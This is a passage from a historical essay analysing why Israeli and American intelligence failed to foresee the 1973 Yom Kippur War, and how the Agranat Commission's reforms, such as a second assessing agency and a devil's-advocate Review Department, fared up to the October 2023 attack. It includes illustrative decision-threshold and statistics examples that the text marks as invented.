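Some historians place the failure earlier, in Meir's diplomacy. Kipnis argues that Israel turned down a chance to negotiate with Egypt in 1973, and that Nixon and Kissinger then put off any peace initiative until after the Israeli election due at the end of October. Daigle, reviewing Kipnis's book, counts him among the scholars who see the war as a political failure by Israeli leaders. Kissinger called the war the result of "a failure of political analysis on the part of its victims".

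Oren gives the example of Meir's meeting with Nixon and Kissinger on 1 March 1973, when the most she would concede was to move Israeli forces a few dozen kilometres back from the canal. Sadat cared less about the distance than about a guarantee that Israel would eventually withdraw completely.

Marwan's report gives this argument some support. When Zamir said that a war would spoil Egypt's chances of reaching an understanding with Kissinger, Marwan replied that nobody in Egypt had any hope of achieving anything through political contacts. Israel might have changed that by being more forthcoming, but no one can know whether Sadat would have accepted terms that Meir could have persuaded her cabinet to approve.

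Still, this argument mostly explains why Egypt went to war, not why most of Israel's army was at home when the attack came. If anything, a government that had decided to keep Sinai and wait needed good warning more, because it was leaving Sadat with fewer alternatives to fighting.

American pressure shaped the decision not to strike first. Kissinger had advised two Israeli ambassadors that Israel must never appear to have started a war, and Meir followed that advice. The next day, with the front collapsing, she regretted it. Tsoref quotes her as saying that if Israel were ever in such a position again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start". Dayan also applied Kissinger's advice to mobilisation, but Meir, who had the final say, did not.

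### How likely war had to be

AMAN and its critics have argued mostly about whether the probability of war was low. Someone deciding whether to mobilise also has to weigh the harm mobilising would do against the harm it would prevent. As an invented example, suppose that mobilising does 1 unit of harm, in lost work and diplomatic trouble, and prevents 20 units if war comes. If the chance of war is *p*, mobilising prevents 20 × *p* units of harm on average, so it is worth doing when 20 × *p* is greater than 1, or when the chance of war is above 5%.

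In this example, a 10% chance is twice what the government needs to act, while at 2% it should leave people at work. Both chances are low by any ordinary standard, so a minister could not decide what to do from the phrase "low probability" alone. AMAN did not attach a number to the phrase, and "lower than low" was no clearer.

Mobilising at a 5% chance of war would also take resolve, because a government that did so would mobilise unnecessarily nineteen times out of twenty and only break even. Elazar had already spent 60 million pounds on one alert that ended without a war.

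The threshold also depends on things other than the chance of war. The table keeps the invented numbers but changes what the leaders believe.

| What the leaders believe | Cost of mobilising | Loss if war finds the army unmobilised | Mobilise if the chance of war is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A call-up would also do serious political damage | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| The regular army can hold, so the loss would be small | 1 | 4 | 25% |
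| A warning is 90% certain to come in time | 1 | 20 | about 34% |
| A call-up would do serious political damage, and the regulars can hold | 3 | 4 | 75% |

In the fourth row, if the government waits and war comes, there is a 90% chance that it gets a warning and mobilises then, losing 1 unit, and a 10% chance that it gets no warning and loses 20. If there is a war, a government that waited therefore loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 units on average. A government that mobilises at once loses 1 unit whether or not there is a war, so mobilising at once is better only when the chance of war is above 1 / 2.9, or about 34%.

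Israel's leaders held some version of all these beliefs on 5 October. On the evening of the 6th, Dayan said on television that Israel had not mobilised until it was certain that war would break out. He had reason to make the delay sound deliberate, but his explanation fits his behaviour that morning, when he was not persuaded to call up the whole reserve even by a 99% chance of war. Elazar was willing to act on a lower probability. In April he had spent heavily on preparations although he and Zeira both thought war improbable, and on 6 October he asked for the large call-up straight away.

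Oren is therefore right about one kind of second opinion. Leaders who believed the last three rows of the table would still have waited if the Mossad had put the chance of war at 15% when AMAN's "low" meant 5%. But by Bar-Joseph's count, five of AMAN's six senior analysts thought war was certain or highly likely. Hearing that would have been enough to persuade nearly anyone not to wait, except perhaps Dayan.

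Ministers could have questioned the other numbers without a second intelligence agency. They could have asked Elazar whether the regular army could hold, and Meir how much political damage a call-up would do. But the 90% in the fourth row, like the chance of war itself, came from AMAN. Zeira had promised in May to warn of a canal crossing, and on 5 October Elazar was still counting on that warning.

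## The same mistake in Washington, where several agencies assessed the danger

The United States did not foresee the war either, although it had no assessment monopoly. The CIA, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) each had the staff and authority to judge whether Egypt and Syria would attack. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted foreign communications and sent its reports to all three. On important questions the agencies agreed on a joint paper, called a National Intelligence Estimate, in which they could record dissents.

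None of the four agencies gave American leaders a clear written warning in the autumn of 1973, which suggests that having several assessors is not enough to prevent a mistake like AMAN's. But INR had given a clear warning in May, and by September some of the NSA's analysts believed war was coming.

### The joint estimate of May 1973

The Americans followed the same spring scare as the Israelis. On 5 May the CIA's *Middle East Military Situation* (1973) told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that Sadat would probably not try a major operation within six weeks.

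The agencies' joint estimate, the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), followed on 17 May. It called substantial fighting "unlikely in the next few weeks" and interpreted Sadat's threats as an attempt to make the United States press Israel. But it also said that if diplomacy disappointed him again, the temptation to use force "might prove irresistible". In that case Egypt would attack "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains".

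That describes well why Sadat went to war, but the estimate was much less accurate about what his army could do. According to the estimate, Egypt could not seize and hold any part of Sinai against Israeli opposition, and a second front in Syria "would matter little in military terms". In July the CIA and DIA repeated in a joint study that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force.

According to the estimate, the danger would probably rise after a United Nations debate in early June and again after Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later that month. AMAN had set no such dates for reconsidering its assessment. The debate and the summit gave Sadat nothing he wanted, but nobody began a new estimate until 30 September, according to *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, Ford and Nyren, 2013), the booklet that accompanies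 the CIA's declassified documents.

### The State Department's warning

No agency dissented from the joint estimate in May, but two weeks later INR judged war more likely. In a memorandum to the acting secretary of state on 31 May, INR's director, Ray Cline, warned that renewed fighting by autumn would become "a better than even bet" if the United Nations debate produced no movement. According to the joint estimate, war would not necessarily be probable even after a disappointing summer.

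Roger Merrick, INR's desk officer for Egypt, wrote the paper with help from two colleagues. He argued that Sadat would fight to draw the great powers into the dispute, not to achieve particular military objectives. He also foresaw "prolonged oil embargoes" against the United States. At a 1998 conference, Merrick explained that Sadat had run out of political alternatives and that his forces were already in place without having caused much alarm.

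The State Department's Middle East office rejected the forecast, and Kissinger tried to get the two offices to reconcile their views, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The group reports that he and other senior officials felt no alarm because the Israelis kept telling them there was no danger. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) reports that the forecast did make some people in the department keener on negotiations. In late June, Secretary of State William Rogers proposed secret talks between Egypt and Israel, but Nixon did not want him to proceed.

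By the end of September INR had dropped its warning. Kissinger, who had just replaced Rogers, asked for a quick assessment on 30 September, and INR answered that an Egyptian or Syrian attack was possible but "dubious". Merrick recalled that the argument with the Middle East office went on until the war, so he may have kept his view after his bureau abandoned it. Cline said in 1988 that he had written a private note on 5 October calling war probably imminent, but could not get it to Kissinger in time. Cline had quarrelled with Kissinger and left the department soon after the war began, so his recollection needs stronger evidence than is available.

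The official post-mortem called the May paper "a case of wisdom lost". Shryock, who bore much of the responsibility for the post-mortem programme, called the loss "the biggest mystery of all" in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (1977), and admitted that the post-mortem had not really solved it. False alarms were probably part of the reason, as they were in Israel. But the condition in Merrick's forecast had been met over the summer, so INR had more reason to believe the forecast in September than in May.

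### What the NSA was not allowed to write

According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, which summarises the agency's own account, an intern in the NSA's Middle East office concluded in September that war was imminent, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. The NSA could not circulate this conclusion as an assessment because a government directive barred it from producing "finished intelligence", meaning judgments drawn from all the available sources. It could only report what it had intercepted and leave the other agencies to interpret it.

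The NSA sent analysts about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations. The Pike Committee, a House of Representatives inquiry, later found that few analysts had time to read more than a small part of them. *NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) adds that some of the evidence was highly technical. For example, the Egyptians had changed how they protected their communications, which alarmed NSA specialists but looked to other analysts like part of an exercise. The committee concluded that the NSA often had the right answer but that its customers "probably did not fully understand what NSA was really saying".

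On 4 October the NSA sent the intern to brief the CIA in person, which was unusual. She did not persuade the CIA's analysts, and that afternoon the agencies judged war unlikely in their joint Watch Report. Shryock knew of only one warning, which was unofficial, reached a handful of officials and was never put in writing. He seems to mean this briefing. Keeley thinks the NSA's managers should have sent senior people with the intern.

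The Mossad was in a similar position in Israel, but Zvi Zamir could telephone the prime minister's office when he was sure. The NSA instead sent a junior analyst to persuade the people who had already concluded the opposite.

Keeley goes too far, however, in treating the September view as the settled conclusion of the whole agency. The account he relies on says that more and more analysts came to expect war, and the NSA wrote it for its own staff nearly thirty years later. Most of the original reports are still secret. The National Security Archive's *The Secrecy Court of Last Resort* (2009) explains that when a declassification panel released much of the post-mortem, it withheld the discussion of communications intelligence. Outsiders therefore cannot check how clear the intercepts were. But the directive plainly did harm, because a page saying that the NSA expected an attack, and why, would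 have been much harder to overlook than 200 separate reports.

### The last week

The CIA had alarming reports from its own agents too. According to one dated 29 September, Syria planned to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front, and brigade commanders already had their orders. An earlier report described a joint operation in which Egypt and Syria would move their forces "under the guise of training".

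The agencies' assessments barely changed:

| Date | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | CIA | The military moves looked "very ominous", but Sadat was relying on political and economic pressure |
| 30 September | INR | An attack in the near future was "dubious" |
| 4 October | Joint Watch Report | Major hostilities remained "unlikely for the immediate future" |
| 5 October | CIA | The Egyptians "do not appear to be preparing for a military offensive" |
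| 6 October | CIA | An attack made "little sense" for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president |
| 6 October, after the war had started | Joint Watch Committee | There was no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive |

The DIA made similar judgments. According to several CIA officers, its senior estimators tended to accept Israeli evaluations uncritically and overruled junior analysts who were more cautious. Their description resembles Bar-Joseph's account of AMAN, although they worked for a rival agency. The CIA also had internal disagreements of this kind. Some of the officers who ran its agents were more worried than its analysts, but could not persuade them to give a stronger warning.

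In 2013, a CIA analyst named Kovar told a conference about a memorandum he had drafted for Kissinger shortly before the war. It said that a Syrian attempt to retake the Golan "has no hope of success". "My hand didn't tremble," he said, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). Kovar was right that the Syrian attack would fail. But he wrongly treated this as a reason it would not happen, even though the joint estimate had warned in May that Egypt might start a war it expected to lose.

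### How much the Americans relied on Israel

A few weeks after the war began, Cline said that the Americans had been "brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". He had an obvious reason to blame someone else, but there is better evidence that he was partly right. Penney and colleagues write that the American agencies relied heavily on Israel for information and judgments, and found it hard to disagree with the Israelis about Israel's security. William Colby, the director of the CIA, also concluded that the United States had too few sources of its own in the region.

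Deferring to Israel was sensible up to a point, because the Israelis had usually been right and had far more to lose. But Shryock writes that Israel's calm reinforced American analysts' belief that there would be no war. Analysts who had already used AMAN's judgment in forming that belief should not have counted the calm as further evidence.

American assessments could also reassure the Israelis. According to the NSA's account, the Israelis were becoming less sure in early October and asked the Americans for guidance, but received none. An Israeli officer who knew that the CIA also expected peace might have felt more confident, without knowing how much of the CIA's confidence had come from AMAN.

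Kissinger suspected that Israel had played down the danger to keep him from using it to press Israel for concessions. If so, the Americans were relying on an assessment that the Israelis had adjusted for diplomatic reasons. But the Israelis said much the same to one another in private, and they had not mobilized most of their army.

Israel's influence cannot explain the whole mistake, because the Americans had their own theory. According to Shryock, they reasoned that an attack would end in disaster for the Arabs, that any rational leader could see this, and that Sadat and Asad were rational. This argument did not depend on whether Egypt had the bombers or missiles that the conception required. It probably rested partly on prejudice. The CIA wrote in a 1971 handbook that the Arab soldier "lacks the necessary physical and cultural qualities" to fight well.

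Kissinger later said that Western analysts had not taken seriously the idea of starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect. Rezk challenges this explanation in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, and the papers of May 1973 support her. Both the joint estimate and INR had described a leader who might rationally fight a war he could not win. The analysts understood the idea in May but were no longer applying it by October.

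The best evidence that the Americans were not simply copying AMAN is that they did not change their minds when Israel did on 6 October. That morning the Israelis told them that an attack was imminent, but according to Enterprise's *Relive the 1973 war through the declassified CIA briefings*, the Americans discounted the warning. A White House paper written that morning reported that American intelligence thought the Soviet evacuation was more likely due to a quarrel between the Arabs and Moscow than to a coming war.

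The State Department and the CIA also did not know that Brezhnev had warned Nixon and Kissinger in June that war might break out, because Kissinger had not told them. After the war, Colby complained to Kissinger that "the back channel in many instances is becoming the main channel". Adding more agencies would not have solved this, since Kissinger could have kept the warning from them too.

### What the post-mortem found

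Colby ordered a post-mortem soon after the attack, and a staff separate from the agencies' analysts finished it in December 1973. They read everything relevant that the agencies had published since May, along with thousands of raw reports, and interviewed scores of officials. They concluded that the evidence of a coming attack had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. They found no official warning from any office responsible for finished intelligence, and they called the agencies' main conclusions about the likelihood of war "starkly" wrong.

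The post-mortem blamed the analysts' attachment to their theory much more than any shortage of information, yet most of its recommendations were about handling information. One was to issue a single joint report in a crisis instead of the usual four, which would have spared officials some reading but left fewer places for disagreement to appear. Shryock noted that only one proposal, to find a regular way of presenting the views of "devil's advocates", dealt directly with preconceptions.

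Colby wanted more disagreement. He thought the intelligence reaching the White House had come too much from the CIA, and he later encouraged the other agencies to compete with it. The government also relaxed some of the limits on what the NSA could write.

### How many assessors did Washington really have?

Israelis use the word "pluralism" for having several bodies independently assess the same danger. Washington had several agencies assessing the danger, but it is less clear that they did so independently. A formula from statistics shows how much independence matters.

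Suppose that *n* agencies each estimate the chance of war, and that each estimate misses the right figure by some error. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two agencies. It is 0 if one agency's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. A government that averages the *n* estimates does as well as if it had averaged this many fully independent ones:

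effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If each agency's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated estimates has an error variance of *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *v* / *m*. Setting these equal and solving for *m* gives the formula for the effective number.

For four agencies with *r* = 0.8, it is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2, so the government gets little more from four agencies than it would from one.

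| Correlation between errors | Effective number from four agencies | The most that any number of agencies could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.8 is invented, and nobody could measure the real figure from a single war. The real figure would be 0.8 if, for example, four fifths of the variance in each agency's error came from something they all shared, such as Israel's assessment or the belief that only an irrational leader would attack.

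The formula also assumes that the agencies are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that their errors cancel out in the long run. The last assumption favors Washington, because if every agency underrated the Arab armies out of the same prejudice, averaging their estimates would not correct for it.

Only three of the four agencies could write assessments, and three agencies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones. The NSA worked from the intercepts, so its errors might have had a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the others. In that case, letting it write assessments too would have lowered the average correlation across all six pairs of agencies to 0.5 and raised the effective number to 1.6. Adding any number of agencies that thought like the CIA would have raised it less.

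An average can hide a disagreement that a government needs to understand. If three agencies say 5% and one says 60%, the average is about 19%, but a sensible minister would want to know why the fourth disagrees. Several people in Washington could have started that discussion, including the junior analysts at the DIA, the NSA's intern and Merrick, but by October no agency's written assessment supported them. Hardly any of the disagreement among the people working on the problem appeared in what they sent to the White House.

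Still, INR gave senior officials a forecast of war four months in advance, with the right season and motive, and AMAN produced nothing comparable. But having separate agencies did not make anyone return to the forecast when its condition came true.

The American case is also an imperfect guide to what a second agency would have done in Israel, because the Americans could defer to an ally that knew the front better and would be the one attacked. The Mossad would have had no such ally to follow, although it would have had the same documents from Marwan as AMAN.

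## The Agranat Commission's remedies and what became of them

After the war, Israel set out to end AMAN's monopoly on the national estimate. Most of the remedies it considered dated back ten years.

### The report of 1963

Israel once had something like a second opinion on AMAN's assessments. *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis* (Oren, 2022) describes how Isser Harel, who headed both the Mossad and the internal security service, Shin Bet, twice challenged AMAN for being too optimistic. The second time, in the early 1960s, Harel insisted that German scientists were helping Egypt build terrible weapons. The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, preferred AMAN's calmer view, and Harel resigned in 1963. AMAN's director then ran the Mossad as well for about a year.

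Ben-Gurion was about to retire, and he was worried about his successors. He had also been defence minister, so AMAN worked for him in both jobs. A prime minister who did not hold both posts would depend on whatever intelligence came through the defence minister. He asked Yigael Yadin, a former Chief of Staff turned archaeologist, and Ze'ev Sherf, a long-serving cabinet secretary, to look at how the services divided their work.

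They reported on 31 July 1963 to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. They wanted him to receive assessments from several points of view and through more than one channel. They suggested strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research department so it could write independent political assessments. They also proposed an intelligence adviser who would sit in on the prime minister's meetings with the heads of the services, question the people who wrote the assessments and, where necessary, see the raw reports.

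Shmuel Even, a former AMAN researcher, describes what happened next in *Commissions Reviewing the Israeli Intelligence Community* (2007). A committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, discussed the proposals that September without having the report. Some members feared that an adviser would become too powerful, as Harel had been. The Foreign Ministry's department did not grow and may have shrunk. Eshkol gave Sherf and then Harel an advisory role, but Harel left within a year, apparently because he thought he had too little authority.

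Eshkol had little reason to press the matter, because he too was his own defence minister until June 1967. The arrangement that had worried Ben-Gurion began when Dayan took over that post and was still in place under Meir in 1973.

### The commission and whom it blamed

During the war Meir promised an investigation in which "heads would not roll". Public pressure forced her to go further, and in November 1973 the government set up a state commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The other members were Supreme Court judge Moshe Landau, State Comptroller Yitzhak Nebenzahl, and former Chiefs of Staff Haim Laskov and Yadin.

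The government asked the commission to examine the intelligence from the days before the war, how officers and ministers had assessed it, and how the army had prepared and fought until it contained the attack. In January 1974 Israel Galili suggested that the commission also investigate a charge that he, Meir and Dayan had made policy without the rest of the cabinet. According to the Israel State Archives, nothing came of the suggestion.

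The commission held 140 sessions that winter and heard 58 witnesses. It published its first conclusions on 1 April 1974, in a booklet of about forty pages. *The Agranat Commission*, on yom-kippur-1973.info, covers the later reports and their release. The second report, in July, ran to 423 pages, of which the public could read six. The final report of January 1975 had 1,511 pages, and JTA's *Cabinet Ministers Studying Report by Agranat Committee* puts the public portion at 42. Israelis knew whom the commission blamed but could read little of its reasoning until 1995, when scholars gained access to most of the withheld pages. That edition still left out 48 pages about intelligence.

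The commission recommended removing Zeira and Shalev from their posts. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, it recommended the same for Yona Bandman, the head of the Egyptian branch, and David Gedaliah, who had held back Siman-Tov's papers. It also recommended removing Elazar and Shmuel Gonen, the commander of the southern front. It praised Meir for calling up the reserves on 6 October and found that Dayan had not been obliged to order more precautions than the General Staff had recommended.

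### Did the commission spare the politicians?

Elazar resigned the next day and told the cabinet that the commission had not judged him and Dayan "according to the same criteria". Many Israelis agreed. When the final report came out, JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* described a belief that the panel had protected the politicians at the army's expense.

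Oren argues more specifically in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that the commission depicted Meir and Dayan as wholly dependent on AMAN's assessment, so that AMAN's mistake excused them. He adds that Yadin went easy on Meir because he wanted to join her cabinet. Oren offers no evidence for this motive, and Yadin was only one of the commission's five members.

The commission's defenders can reply that it never claimed to settle whether ministers should resign. It wrote that it had considered only their direct responsibility and that their responsibility to parliament was a separate matter. Haim Zadok, the justice minister, told the cabinet that the report had not absolved anyone of responsibility to parliament. Demonstrators demanded resignations, Meir announced hers on 10 April, and the next government did not include Dayan.

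This answer is reasonable for Meir, but it doesn't explain the treatment of Dayan, because the commission did rule on his direct responsibility. It held that Elazar should have asked for a partial call-up on the facts he had, even if the enemy's intentions were unclear. Dayan had many of the same facts. The commission noted that nobody had ever made the defence minister a "Super Chief of Staff", which is a fair legal point. But it excused Dayan for relying on his advisers, even though it blamed Elazar partly for doing the same.

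The dispute matters for the remedies too. If the leaders erred because they had only one source of assessments, the obvious remedy was to give them more. The minutes suggest that relying on one source was only part of the problem, since Dayan resisted a full call-up even after Marwan's warning. Shmuel Even criticizes the commission for treating intelligence as something the services deliver to a prime minister. He thinks it should have recommended regular discussions in which leaders could learn what an estimate assumed, what information was missing and how good the sources were.

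The commission did make some proposals about the government itself. It wanted a small ministerial committee on security, because the old one had grown to include 17 of the 24 ministers and then stopped meeting. It also found that the law did not clearly define who controlled the army. In 1976, a Basic Law made the Chief of Staff subject to the government and subordinate to the defence minister.

### The adviser

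The commission's proposals for the intelligence services closely resembled those of 1963, unsurprisingly, since Yadin contributed to both. On 2 April 1974 Meir told her ministers that AMAN should probably no longer be the only source of the national assessment. Her government fell within days, so responsibility for the reforms passed to Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister in June.

The adviser was to have a small, first-rate staff and access to all the services' information, so that the prime minister could form a view independent of AMAN's. Rabin appointed Rehavam Ze'evi, a reserve general, and also made him responsible for counter-terrorism. Ze'evi resigned in 1976. His successor, Yehoshafat Harkabi, left after about seven months, following the change of government in 1977. Nobody replaced him, and neither man seems to have had much influence on the estimates.

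Zamir blamed politics and AMAN, which did not want to lose its pre-eminence. According to Roll's summary of his account, Defence Minister Shimon Peres and Foreign Minister Yigal Allon did not want Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence. Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel.

Even puts more weight on the prime ministers' wishes. They disliked discussing secrets in front of an extra person a commission had imposed on them, and their military secretaries already did much of the adviser's work. Their reluctance explains the later years better, because Peres and Allon left those posts in 1977 and no later prime minister revived the job. Rabin did without an adviser when he returned to office in 1992, although he consulted a retired general about managing the services.

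The job's design was also flawed. The commission wanted the adviser to help the prime minister reach an independent assessment, but forbade him to come between the prime minister and the heads of the services. An adviser with a handful of staff could hardly redo AMAN's research, and he would add little by merely summarising it.

### The Foreign Ministry and the Mossad

The commission put more hope in the Foreign Ministry than in the Mossad. It wanted the ministry's research department to become an independent body with more and better staff, producing its own political and strategic assessments. The ministry expanded the department, which earned praise for some years. But the Knesset's *The Committee of Enquiry into the Intelligence System* (2004) reported that by then the department had few staff and its contribution to the national assessment was "marginal, even negligible".

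The foreign ministry had no relations with the Arab states when the commission reported, and it dealt mainly with friendly countries. There was also a political reason, according to Even. The foreign minister was often the prime minister's rival, sometimes from the same party, and few prime ministers wanted to strengthen a rival's ministry.

The commission proposed only one change for the Mossad, a unit to assess what the Mossad itself had collected. This turned out to be its most successful idea. The unit grew into a full research division that used information from all the services and sent its own strategic assessments to the same readers as AMAN's. Later heads of the Mossad could bring the division's work to meetings, whereas Zamir had no such department in 1973.

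Zamir's verdict on the reforms became more positive. In a book published in 2011, he wrote that Israel had not learned the lessons of 1973. Zamir (2016), in *Intelligence in the Prime Minister's Bureau*, saw "marked progress" and wrote that all the services' opinions, including their disagreements, were now heard.

### Raw reports and AMAN's remit

The commission also asked for clear rules on which research bodies and ministers should receive raw reports. In 1999 the State Comptroller found that the intelligence services still had no clear enough division of work and responsibility among their research bodies, although they gave most of the necessary subjects some coverage. The Knesset committee wrote in 2004 that co-operation had often fallen well short and had really improved only in recent years. The heads of the services were still negotiating the boundaries between them in a document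 they called the "Magna Carta".

AMAN was supposed to concentrate on military intelligence and leave most political research to civilians. Instead, its political research grew stronger after the war. Roll attributes this mainly to inertia, AMAN's opposition and politicians' lack of interest.

The proposal was a mistake anyway, according to Even. AMAN's error in 1973 was partly one of political assessment, since it missed Sadat's change of plan, and an agency limited to military assessment would have been less likely still to notice it. He also points out that the proposal worked against pluralism, because another body might have gained a monopoly on political assessment if AMAN had given it up.

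He has a good case, though he spent his career in AMAN's research branch. But he doesn't mention one advantage of the commission's idea, which is that it would have kept AMAN from using its theory about Sadat to explain away the Egyptian deployment.

The regional commands gained more from the reforms. Their intelligence departments grew considerably and began to circulate their own assessments of the enemy's capabilities and intentions without needing AMAN's approval. A lieutenant with Siman-Tov's suspicions would still have had to persuade his own superior, but a command that shared those suspicions could now include them in its own written assessments.

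### The Review Department

The commission wanted AMAN to encourage contrary opinions among its analysts and include them in the assessments it sent out. It also asked for constant checks on those assessments, and AMAN set up the Review Department to do them. The commission's other requests were for more civilian analysts and regular rotation of staff; Shalev had run research for six years when the war began.

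Israelis often call the department *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more reasonable". They also call it the devil's advocate, after a Catholic office that existed for almost four centuries. The Hebrew word for "review" shares a root with "criticism", and *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a book on the department by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, calls "review" a poor name because it suggests someone who nitpicks in hindsight.

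The department examines the assessments of all the research bodies, points out where they differ and offers its own views. It has independent status within AMAN. According to Shmuel Even, it shows the prime minister where the services disagree, which was part of the adviser's intended job.

The department answers to AMAN's director, however. Had it existed in 1973, a reviewer could have gone over the heads of Bandman and Shalev but would still have answered to Zeira. A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post after the surprise of October 2023, calls this the department's basic flaw, because its officers depended for promotion on the people they criticised. He adds that most candidates for the work came from inside the intelligence services and tended to share their superiors' outlook. The department also stayed small while the collection units grew, so its staff mostly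 read other analysts' summaries instead of the raw reports. He was arguing for a new body outside the defence establishment, so he had reason to stress the department's faults, but he cites *The Devil's Advocate*, which reached similar conclusions some months before the 2023 attack.

The reliance on summaries may have been a worse handicap than it sounds, because someone whose job is to disagree can persuade people only with his arguments, while a spontaneous objection is itself evidence. As an invented example, suppose ministers put the chance of war at 5%, and an analyst objects to reassuring estimates only when something worries him, which happens before 60% of real attacks and in 10% of false alarms. His objection should raise their estimate to (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 24%. An official who had to argue the opposite every time would object whether or not an attack was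 coming, so his objection alone should leave their estimate at 5%.

| Who objects | Before a real attack | In a false alarm | Chance of war after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst who objects only when worried | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| An official who must always object | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The official can still change minds, but only by producing a fact or an argument the analysts have missed, and he is unlikely to find missed facts in their summaries. The Review Department was somewhere between these extremes, since it could also say what it really thought.

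Outsiders know little about its successes, because when a reviewer persuades an analyst to change a draft, nobody outside AMAN sees the difference. One of the few cases on record is a failure. Before Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May 2000, AMAN stressed the dangers and gave the impression that the situation on the border would be worse afterwards. A devil's advocate paper written inside AMAN described a wide range of opportunities. According to Gilboa, AMAN did not include them in its assessment, and the paper never reached the country's leaders.

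AMAN had particularly expected Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, to send Palestinians from the refugee camps to carry out serious attacks. Hezbollah did try, but Gilboa counts only one success, in March 2002. He adds that the Mossad had exaggerated the dangers too, while those who had argued otherwise went unheard.

### Later committees

An inquiry in 1983 showed that formal responsibility for assessment had moved little. After a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, a state commission found that AMAN's director had foreseen the danger but had not warned of it forcefully enough, and recommended his removal. The head of the Mossad kept his job, although he had given no clear warning at all. He had been in office only a few days, but Even thinks the main reason was that the commission did not regard the Mossad as chiefly responsible for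 assessments, including those about a militia it knew intimately.

Other panels reconsidered the division of labour in the 1980s and 1990s, but the most ambitious review was by the Knesset committee of 2003–04, under Yuval Steinitz, which began with Iraq. Before the American invasion of 2003, both AMAN and the Mossad had judged it nearly certain that Iraq still had some chemical and biological weapons, and scores of missiles that could reach Israel. The Americans found none. The committee thought the judgment just about reasonable on the evidence, but Israel by then had two research bodies with full mandates, and both had been wrong. According to Even, the services had seldom given substantially different assessments, and when they did, the prime minister had no good way to choose between them. Having several agencies also had the disadvantage of dividing a small country's few experts among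 them.

Libya was a different kind of failure, because Israel learned the extent of its nuclear programme from foreign intelligence services and the committee could not say which Israeli agency should have found it. The committee concluded that the boundaries between the agencies were so blurred that almost any failure could be "referred to all of the addresses". In 1974, by contrast, nobody had doubted which agency was responsible for the estimate.

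The committee rejected the idea that any one service should be the "national evaluator". It noted that AMAN was still, thirty years after the war, "the almost exclusive intelligence officer of the State". It proposed an intelligence secretary for the prime minister, a ministerial committee on intelligence and a leading role for the Mossad in political research. It wanted assessments to include the type and reliability of their sources, which would have helped Meir in 1973 more than another opinion about Sadat. It devoted one sentence to the Review Department and the devil's advocate, asking that both be re-examined.

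The committee's outside consultant was a former head of the Mossad, which may have influenced the committee's preference. According to Even, that preference was inconsistent, because the committee criticised AMAN for doing too many things but wanted to give more work to the smaller Mossad. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon gave the report little attention, and the government did not carry out its recommendations.

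The Winograd Commission examined Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah. Its 2007 interim report said that AMAN had on the whole given leaders a broad and accurate picture of Hezbollah, and mostly faulted how the leaders had made their decisions. It still proposed another version of the adviser: a national assessment team inside the National Security Council, the prime minister's policy staff. The team would combine the services' assessments without weakening their direct access to the prime minister. But Even asked how the team could do both, which had also been the difficulty with the adviser. According to Roll, the commission also accepted that AMAN was the national estimator in practice, and advised it to improve its strategic and political research for as long as no one could replace it.

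## The surprise of October 2023, when several bodies shared the task

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began. JNS reports that the IDF counted about 5,500 attackers crossing the border from 6.29 a.m., many of them through 114 breaches in the fence. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the attack killed more than 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and Hamas took 251 others to Gaza.

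By October 2023, Israel had several of the safeguards the Agranat Commission had wanted. More than one service assessed Gaza, the army's regional commands could write their own assessments, and AMAN had a department whose job was to disagree. Israel was still surprised, and more completely than in 1973.

### Who assessed Gaza

AMAN shared the task with Shin Bet, the domestic security service, "although not necessarily equally", as Roll puts it. AMAN had the largest staff of strategic analysts and led the yearly discussions of the national estimate. Shin Bet worked for the prime minister, not the army, and wrote its own reports on Hamas. According to Israel Hayom (2025), Shin Bet alone was responsible for recruiting agents in Gaza.

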